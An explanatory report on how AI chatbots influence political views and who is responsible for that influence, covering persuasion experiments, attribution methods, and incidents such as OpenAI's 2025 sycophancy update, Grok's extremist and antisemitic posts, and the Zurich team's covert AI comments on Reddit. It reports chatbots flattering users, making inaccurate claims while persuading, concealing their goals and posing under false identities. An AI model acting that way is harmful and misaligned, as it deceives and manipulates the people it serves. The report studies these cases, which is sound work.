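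Other results changed much more. When participants gave a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. OpenAI may have changed the product once voting was over, but the researchers had also changed their questions to the past tense, and questions about a finished election may not have triggered the same features.

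Some limits apply to both rounds. Participants had to be willing to install a browser extension, and the researchers wrote the questions. The AI judges may all misjudge what counts as slanted in the same way. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to the user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may understate the full effect of personalisation.

Tests on real accounts are most informative when researchers can switch one component on and off. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 15 people give chatbots psychological questionnaires through their own accounts, and ran the same questionnaires through APIs. A difference between the two sets of answers could come from the product itself or from what it had stored about the user.

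### Evidence about answers, not beliefs

All three main audits belong to the capability layer. Their findings are about products, so they are more realistic than findings about a model alone, but nobody measured whether the answers changed a person's mind. The flattery benchmark had no users, and the user in the delusion audit was a language model. The Princeton participants were real people, but the reported results concern only what ChatGPT wrote for them.

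A headline such as "ChatGPT's memory pushes voters further apart" would therefore need new evidence. A slant of a tenth of a point may have no effect on a reader who already agrees with it, but it could add up over months of questions or matter more to someone undecided. A trial registered in August 2026, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* (2026), is designed to study how a chatbot's memory affects its users' beliefs and is due to run until September 2027.

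### What an audit report should record

Wang and colleagues ask that benchmark reports document how researchers reached the system and the setting in which they tested it. For an audit of influence, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Route:** the chat product, the company's own API or an intermediary.
- **Version:** the exact model name. A name that includes a date usually refers to a fixed version, while one that ends in "latest" can refer to a different model next month.
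- **Dates:** when each test took place, and whether the researchers tested the product and the API at the same time.
- **Account:** new or in regular use, free or paid, and whether memory, search and other tools were on.
- **Instructions:** the full text of any system prompt the researchers added, and a statement that the product's own prompt is unknown if they couldn't see it.
- **Conversation:** the questions, the number of turns, the number of repeats, and whether a person or a model played the user.
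- **Grading:** who or what judged the answers, and how often the judges agreed.
- **Outcome:** whether the researchers measured answers, beliefs or behaviour.

Convovo found that, before the 2026 midterms, GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers when researchers used the API and demanded a single name. These details make the claim checkable. "ChatGPT tells people to vote Democrat" is a different claim, and testing it would require answers from ChatGPT itself.

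## Dividing an effect among the model, its training and its instructions

Suppose readers who use a newspaper's chatbot end up more favourable to a housing tax than readers who don't, and the editor wants to know whether the system prompt is the reason. The editor can test this most directly by giving a random half of the users a plain prompt and keeping the model, search tool and interface the same. Because only the prompt differs between the groups, any difference in their opinions is due to the prompt.

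This comparison shows the prompt's effect on only one model. To learn whether the effect is the same on another, researchers use a factorial design, which tests every combination of the parts. Two models and two prompts, for example, make four groups. The results show the effect of each part and the interaction, which is how much one part's effect changes when the other part changes.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

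*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, applied this approach in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, any extra training, the persuasion strategy in the prompt and whether the chatbot had personal details about the participant. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

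The table gives the effect before each change and the number of points that the change added.

| Change | Effect before | Gain | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | Model |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.1 | Model |
| Extra training on persuasive dialogues, Llama models | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) | Model |
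| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | Product scaffold |
| The same, OpenAI and xAI models | 9.8 | 0.6 | Product scaffold |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | Product scaffold |
| Personal details about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | Mostly product scaffold |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 | Product scaffold |

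Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all for conversation in the same way. When companies had done this training with their own methods, the link between size and persuasiveness was too weak to detect. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness most likely comes from OpenAI's later training. That difference is about as large as the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

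The study's best-known figures are gains of up to 51% from training for persuasion and up to 27% from prompting. The 27% is the increase from 8.3 to 10.6 points with the prompt that asks for facts. The 51% matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the training experiment, which rose from 5.9 points to 9.0. The same method added 28% to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and only about 6% to the companies' models. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are so consistent that there is less to choose between.

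This method left the persuading model unchanged, although the *Levers* study classes it as "post-training". A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, scored at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The second model is therefore part of the product scaffold. A campaign with the right data could add one to a model it rents, as the researchers did with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Training the persuading model itself on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues added almost nothing to its persuasiveness.

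Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts from GPT-4, texts from a small Llama model at successive stages of training, or a neutral text. The researchers first trained the Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing the task. Training it on persuasive arguments then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and a further stage that taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments had no detectable additional effect. The 0.30 therefore applies to a model they had already altered.

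Personalisation added less than half a point on average and never more than one, even though some of the chatbots knew the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. This is a small effect for the technique that dominated earlier fears about political targeting.

A developer controls the first three rows of the table, and whoever configures the product controls most of the others. Their effects aren't fully separate, because every chatbot in the study had instructions to persuade, and even the basic prompt told it to be as persuasive as it could. The table's starting effect of 8.3 points therefore reflects both the models and an instruction, and the study doesn't measure how much the same models would persuade people without one.

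### More claims and less accuracy

The prompt that asked for facts was the most persuasive of the eight. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than the basic prompt. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the study's conditions.

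The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so this is only indirect evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. A prompt that asks for facts may also change the length and tone of the replies. Later work by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with expert persuaders, supports the explanation, since the number of claims also predicted which of the humans did best. But under the information prompt, Grok-3 made more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 (35 compared with 22) and moved people less (11.8 points compared with 15.5).

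When models made more claims, a larger share of them were usually false. The information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3, but only from 90% to 84% for the older GPT-4o. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, since the same wording reduced accuracy far more in some models than in others.

The false claims may be a by-product of the persuasion rather than a cause of it. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Extra training on persuasive dialogues made the Llama models more accurate without making them clearly more persuasive.

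The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal details would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. With that combination, 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

The importance of a prompt also depends on the outcome, so a share of credit worked out for attitudes may be wrong for behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions. The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an assistant was and whether it used the person's context, in a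 2 × 2 experiment with 407 people. The cues that changed persuasion had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the assistant's advice.

### One prompt with opposite effects

Chen and colleagues compared seven frontier models, reusing the information prompt from the *Levers* study word for word. They tested it against a plain instruction to persuade, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In their second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, the chatbots argued against each person's existing view. The figures are the percentage points each combination added to the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

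| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

How models rank in persuasiveness depends on the instructions they are given. Averaged over both prompts, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, but GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The exact order is uncertain because the estimates have standard errors of two to five points, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7.

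A possible explanation from the transcripts is that GPT-5, when given the plain prompt, often urged people to act, such as by calling their representative. Opinions shifted more in conversations where it did this more, but not in those where it cited more sources and numbers. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding about factual claims, although that finding used a count of claims rather than a rating of how prominently the chatbot cited evidence. The tactics were also not randomly assigned, so these links may not be causal.

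Claude and Grok also differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the experiment can show that the difference in effect comes from the model, but not how much each of these factors contributed.

### A slant that nobody asked for

To see what a model does without instructions to persuade, researchers need to compare its default output with output they asked it to slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They had 1,912 Americans read accounts of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The accounts, all factually accurate, came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then answered questions on related issues,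 such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

Readers of the default account were 0.10 points more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, and the liberal prompt roughly doubled that gap. About half of the liberal account's gap was therefore present without any request for a slant.

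The measured effect of the conservative prompt depends on the baseline. Compared with Wikipedia, it moved opinions by 0.11, about half as much as the liberal prompt. Compared with GPT-4o's default, it moved them by 0.21, about twice as much as the liberal prompt. Both calculations use the same four averages. The first shows how the two accounts compare with an encyclopedia, and the second shows what the instructions added.

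Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, and its text may differ from GPT-4o's in more than slant. The default condition also included an instruction to act as a historian and teacher, although GPT-4o still produced liberal framing with a simpler instruction. The effects were small, and Shu and colleagues tested only one model and two events, both left-wing protests.

### What the user knows

An effect can also change while the model and its instructions stay the same. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and used the information prompt to argue for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They varied only what participants saw around the chat window. The chatbot's server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to them.

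Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no notice and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

The label probably failed because participants didn't need it, as at least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but not to explain the chatbot's goal.

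The longer notice disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Learning that a campaign had ordered its chatbot to hide its goal may have put people off more than the goal itself. The experiment also had no group without a persuasive chat, so the 12.6 points may include some change that would have happened anyway, though this doesn't affect the difference between the groups.

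Disclosure had less effect in a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored product after talking to a chatbot that promoted it. A "Sponsored" label and a briefing that some products would be promoted reduced the share to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent reduced the share to 40.7%, perhaps because a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't push as hard. The shoppers saw nothing like the full instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr displayed, which may explain why the disclosure had so little effect.

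### How to share the credit

When parts affect one another, their separate effects don't add up to the total. Suppose four groups talk to different versions of a chatbot, with these invented changes in attitude:

| | Plain prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2 | 6 |
| Strong model | 4 | 12 |

Starting from the weak model and the plain prompt, the strong model alone adds 2 points and the persuasive prompt alone adds 4. Together they add 10. The other 4 points are the interaction, which exists only in combination:

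> interaction = 12 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 4

In the *Levers* study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people 8.5 points and GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 with the seven prompts other than the information prompt. With the information prompt, they moved people 10.4 and 15.5 points. The better model alone added about 2 points and the better prompt alone a little under 2, but the two together added 7. The study estimates the interaction at 3.15 points, with a margin of error from 1.35 to 4.94.

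An earlier, smaller experiment in the same study estimated this interaction at 2.5 points, but zero was within the margin of error. Interactions are hard to measure because they compare the averages of four small groups, whereas an average effect compares two halves of the sample. With equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. A small trial that reports no significant interaction may therefore have had little chance of finding one.

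The Shapley value is a common way to divide the whole gain. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Each part's share is the average of what it contributes when the parts are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Model adds | Prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 2 | 8 |
| Prompt first | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

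The model's share is 4 of the 10 points and the prompt's is 6. With only two parts, each share equals that part's separate effect plus half of the interaction. For GPT-4.5 and the information prompt, the shares are about 3.6 and 3.4 points.

### Why the shares are a convention

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two outcomes equal the sum of the shares for each. These conditions are sensible for dividing money, but the experiment provides only the four averages, and no further data could show that half of the interaction belongs to the prompt. Dividing the 10 points in proportion to the separate effects would be just as consistent, and would give the model 3.3 and the prompt 6.7.

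For practical decisions, it is often more useful to know how much the effect would fall if one part were replaced. Replacing the strong model with the weak one would cut the effect from 12 to 6, and replacing the persuasive prompt with the plain one would cut it from 12 to 4. These losses of 6 and 8 add up to more than the 10 points gained because both include the interaction between model and prompt. Neither loss measures a share of responsibility, which also depends on who knew about the effect and could have prevented it.

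The size of the interaction depends on the unit as well. In the invented example, the strong model doubles the effect, the persuasive prompt triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. Measured in ratios, the parts don't interact at all. The 4 points are a fact about addition on this scale, not about a hidden link between the model and the prompt. (In the GPT-4.5 case, some interaction remains even in ratios.)

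The shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the comparison starts from a mediocre prompt instead of the plain one, and this prompt moves people by 4 points with the weak model and 8 with the strong one. The final product still moves people by 12 points, but the gain to divide is now 8. The Shapley value gives 5 of these points to the model and 3 to the prompt, so the model now has the larger share. A developer could play down the model's part by choosing the plain prompt as the baseline, and a campaign could play down its instructions by choosing the mediocre one.

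The result also depends on which parts are listed. Suppose the strong model's advantage comes from its size and its training, and neither helps without the other. Counting them as two parts raises their combined Shapley share from 4 points to about 4.7, even though the chatbot is the same. Anyone who reports that "60% of the effect came from the prompt" should therefore also report the four averages, the baseline and the rule for dividing the effect.

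### Working from outside

A journalist or academic usually has access to only one of the four combinations, the product on sale. They can still compare people who use it with people who don't in a trial. This supports a claim about the whole product at a given time, such as "In October, this chatbot raised support for the tax by 12 points compared with no chatbot", but it doesn't show how much of the 12 points came from the model, its training or its instructions.

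If the product runs on a public model, outsiders may be able to test that model through the API with a plain prompt, provided it behaves like the version inside the product. In the invented example, they would measure 4 points and could conclude that everything the company added, including search and memory as well as the prompt, accounts for 8 points with this model. They couldn't tell how much of the 8 would remain with a weaker model, because only the company can run its hidden instructions on another one.

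Researchers can fill some gaps by studying changes that a company makes on its own schedule. If the company replaces the model and keeps everything else the same, a trial run before and after the switch measures the new model's effect under the existing instructions. Comparing the results with those for a similar product that didn't change at that time helps rule out other causes, such as a news event. However, companies often change several things at once without saying so, and the comparison then measures the combined effect of the whole update.

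Outsiders have the most control over the user's side. They can randomly assign people to switch memory on or off or to ask a question in a different way. They can also display a notice next to a commercial chatbot without the company's help, much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did on their own survey page. With such an experiment, they can find something that reduces the effect, though they may not learn what the model contributed.

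Transcripts are a weaker substitute. A chatbot that makes 25 factual claims per conversation when its rivals make five deserves a closer look, but the evidence linking factual claims to persuasion is too mixed to judge from a count how persuasive the chatbot is.

When an outsider can ask the company or a regulator for something, results from the same model with a plain prompt, tested on similar users in the same weeks, would supply the missing comparison and be more useful than the text of the system prompt. The text shows what the company asked the model to do, but not what effect the request had. For example, an instruction to use facts and evidence made Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half.

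## When influence should be attributed to an organisation

An organisation can be responsible for an influence that it did little to cause. Suppose experiments show that the newspaper's chatbot favours the housing tax almost entirely because of the model's training. The newspaper may still be responsible for its readers' change of mind if the editor noticed the lean in testing and put the chatbot on the front page because of it. Readers could not have used the chatbot without the firm that rents out the computers, but nobody would hold that firm responsible for their views on tax.

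What caused the influence is therefore a separate question from who is responsible for it. Experiments can identify the cause by changing one part of the system at a time. Responsibility also depends on what people knew and chose, and three tests help to determine it.

An organisation can hardly be blamed for an influence it had no means of preventing. Asking who could have changed the outcome therefore rules some parties out, but it seldom leaves only one. If a newspaper's AI tool influences a reader, for example, the developer could have retrained the model, the newspaper could have rewritten the prompt and the reader could have stopped using the tool.

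One test for attribution is whether the organisation knew, or should have known, about the influence. It should have known if ordinary testing would have revealed the influence or if an earlier incident had given warning. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by never looking.

Influence can be attributed to an organisation when it results from decisions made there, such as choosing the training reward, writing the system prompt or approving the launch. A deliberate attempt to change people's minds counts more heavily than an oversight. But showing that nobody made a decision doesn't remove the organisation's responsibility, since leaving a default setting unreviewed is part of how it runs the product.

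Two organisations can each be fully responsible for the same influence. Responsibility doesn't have to add up to a fixed total the way shares of a measured effect do.

### Divided control and limited sight

The tests are easy to apply when one company does everything, but many products combine parts from several companies. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call this arrangement an AI supply chain and use "cascade" for the way its components act on one another's results.

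In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service reads the messages and classifies the situation as a crisis. The chatbot's server then passes a crisis plan to an openly available language model, which writes a reply suited to someone in serious trouble. The company also receives a formal report, although the employee was only momentarily stressed.

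Every component here may have worked as its maker intended. The firm behind the classifier may never learn what the classifier's verdict led to. The model's developer doesn't know that a classifier stood in front of the model, and the employer can't see how the classifier reached its verdict. Neumann and Singh argue that this is usual. Each party sees and controls roughly the part it manages, so typically nobody can observe the whole. They borrow a comparison with soup, in which the cook can't take one ingredient back out and the fault may lie in the combination, not in any single ingredient.

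Audits only partly make up for this, because an audit of the finished application may show that something went wrong but not why. Published weights let outsiders examine the model, but the software around it can stay hidden. AI agents that choose their own tools will make the problem worse, because the chain can differ from one request to the next.

Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often harm comes from a combination of parts. Someone is still responsible when each party can see only part of the system. The employer in the example chose to combine a crisis classifier with a chatbot and a reporting system, and only the employer could have tested the whole system before employees used it. An organisation that assembles parts it can't inspect accepts a risk, and being unable to see inside them is a weak excuse when it could have tested the combined system's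 output.

With a large consumer chatbot, where one company trains the model and runs the product, the main gap in visibility is between the company and everyone else. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chat products in November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts also reportedly omitted descriptions of the model's tools.

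### OpenAI's flattery update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT very sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is unusually open about how the company decided to release the update.

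The update involved reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like agreement. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

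Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but none of the tests used to decide launches measured it. Faced with good test results and a few testers' concerns, OpenAI chose to launch the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

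The A/B test involved real users, but it measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A model that flatters people should do well on all of these, so flattery came close to counting in the model's favour.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update | Model |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release | Model |
| 26–27 April | Watched early use and feedback | None |
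| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery | Product scaffold |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o | Model |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished, after about 24 hours | Model |

A quick fix shows who controls a product, but it may not show where the fault arose. Training had produced the model's flattery. Sunday's change to the system prompt only suppressed it, and OpenAI replaced the model the next day. Someone who saw the flattery subside after the prompt change could easily have concluded that the old prompt had caused it.

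OpenAI passes all three tests. It trained the model, built the product and ran it, so nobody else could have prevented the episode. It had not measured the flattery, but it had discussed the risk, had no launch test for it and had heard its own testers' doubts, which is enough for "should have known". It also explicitly decided to launch. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the result, but users were rating single replies and did not know how much weight the company would give their ratings. OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly, and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

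OpenAI's own explanation is credible about the decision to launch, because it is an admission, but outsiders can't check its account of the training. OpenAI also published no measurement of how the flattery affected people. The episode supports a firm claim about how ChatGPT behaved and who was responsible for it, but we don't know how many people made foolish decisions that week because of it.

### Grok's changed instructions

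Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and runs it on X, Musk's social network. Grok's replies caused outrage in May and July 2025. Both times, xAI traced the behaviour to instructions given to Grok but said much less about who had added them.

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI added that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

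CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reported that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" but did not identify the person. In Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI mentions a modification but not who made it. The public therefore has the company's account of what kind of change caused the behaviour, but does not know who was behind it or why.

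If the account is right, one person made the decision and broke the rules in doing so. xAI still bears some responsibility, because it decided who could edit the prompt and what checks an edit had to pass. It had also had a warning. In February, Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Grok had briefly blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and that the co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change. Three months later, someone could still change the prompt without approval.

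After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line the same day, NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users.

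On 11 July, xAI gave a different explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a code update had added obsolete instructions to Grok on X, where they stayed active for 16 hours. According to xAI, staff experimented with the wording and found three lines that together led Grok to echo the extremist posts already in a thread. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

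The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people was not in the history of xAI's published prompts. An outsider studying that history would have found the line from the holiday weekend and probably blamed it instead. Publishing prompts helps only if the company publishes everything that reaches the model.

xAI's experiments were the right way to find the cause, and only xAI could run them. But the company quoted no results, and the instructions may not be the whole explanation. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, since developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. The split between model and prompt would matter a great deal if two firms were involved. Here xAI was in charge of both. Its July account mentions a code update but not who wrote or approved it, and responsibility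 for the outcome doesn't have to wait for a name.

xAI says it intended neither the May episode nor the July one. Slower changes to Grok look more deliberate. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Some of the changes directly followed complaints from Musk. As quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A company can be responsible for trying to slant its model's answers even when the attempt doesn't have the intended effect. As with ChatGPT's flattery, the evidence covers only the model's text, and nobody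 measured whether any reader's politics changed.

### A university as the deploying organisation

The organisation deploying the AI need not be a technology company. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. They used the accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments without telling anyone. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe the experiment and analyse 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?*

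The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In one version of the experiment, it also trained GPT-4o further on past comments that had changed a poster's mind. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, used another model to compare them, and posted the winner after a random delay to look natural. To personalise the replies, the team used other models to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. In some instructions, the team told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

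The AI claimed an identity of its own in about 43% of the comments, and its roles elsewhere in the forum included trauma counsellor. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

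The public archive doesn't record which model wrote each comment, so nobody outside the team can tell whether GPT-4o, Claude or Llama wrote under a given false identity, let alone how much each contributed to any change of mind. This hardly affects who is responsible, because the researchers chose the forum, the secrecy and the profiling. They also knew what the accounts were doing and could have stopped them at any time during those four months.

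The model makers may also bear some responsibility. OpenAI's usage policies restricted fake online engagement and required disclosure when people were dealing with an automated system. Customers who broke these rules were at fault, but the rules also show that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of use. OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have looked for it in the requests they received. Meta had much less chance of detecting it because it publishes Llama's weights.

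How much influence the accounts had is uncertain. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, and the publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. Real people reported these changes of opinion outside a laboratory, but deltas alone don't show that the posters would have kept their old views if only humans had replied.

### Outsiders who shape the answers

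People with no connection to the developer or the deployer can also change what a chatbot writes. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for the board of the Denver area's Regional Transit District. When people asked chatbots about the race, the answers suggested that the office didn't exist. The candidate arranged profiles on the election site Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents, so that the site would list the race and the chatbots could find it.

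Campaign consultants now routinely give this sort of advice. One told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use. Jordan Haines's team at Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation, built a tool that tracks what chatbots write about candidates. He thinks candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots write, though he has an interest in that being true. A candidate can add a page to the web but can't control whether a search tool finds it or how much the model relies on it.

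The Denver candidate made the answers more accurate for his rivals as well as for himself. If he had instead planted false stories about his rivals, he would have been responsible for the lie whether or not a chatbot repeated it. The chatbot's operator would be responsible for repeating it if the operator knew, or could easily have found out, that its search tool relied on such pages.

In July 2025, X's users were outsiders of this kind. Some of them wrote the extremist posts that Grok imitated, and they are responsible for those posts. But xAI had instructed Grok to match a thread's tone, which gave users an influence over its replies that they would not otherwise have had.

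### What courts have decided

American courts have begun to hear cases in which families blame a chatbot's design for a death. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The first major ruling came on 21 May 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to support the claims, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened.

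Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product liability law didn't apply. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. One court had refused to treat a violent video game as a product when its content had allegedly inspired a killing, but a Florida court had accepted the Lyft app as one when an injured man alleged that its design had distracted a driver. The judge in Garcia's case made the same distinction, treating Character Technologies' app as a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or any way to filter out indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as "Uhm".

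This distinction is harder to make for a chatbot than for a ride-hailing app. A flattering sentence is an expression and the training reward that led the model to flatter is a design choice, but users encounter that choice only through the sentences the model produces.

Garcia also sued Google, where the app's two founders had worked on language models before they left to start the company. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let those claims proceed as well, because Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google and that Google had supplied computing services tailored to the start-up's needs while knowing of the dangers through its own staff's research. It would not have been enough to allege that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public.

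The different claims in the case put different weight on control and knowledge:

| Claim | What the defendant must have known | What the defendant must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Nothing in particular | Made or distributed a defective product that caused the harm |
| Liability of a component's maker | Nothing in particular | Supplied a defective component, or taken a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective |
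| Negligence | That the risk was foreseeable | Created the risk while in a position to control it |
| Aiding and abetting | Actual knowledge of the wrongdoing | Given substantial help, beyond routine business services |

As the table shows, both sides care so much about the word "product" because if a chatbot is a product, a family may not have to prove that the company knew of the defect.

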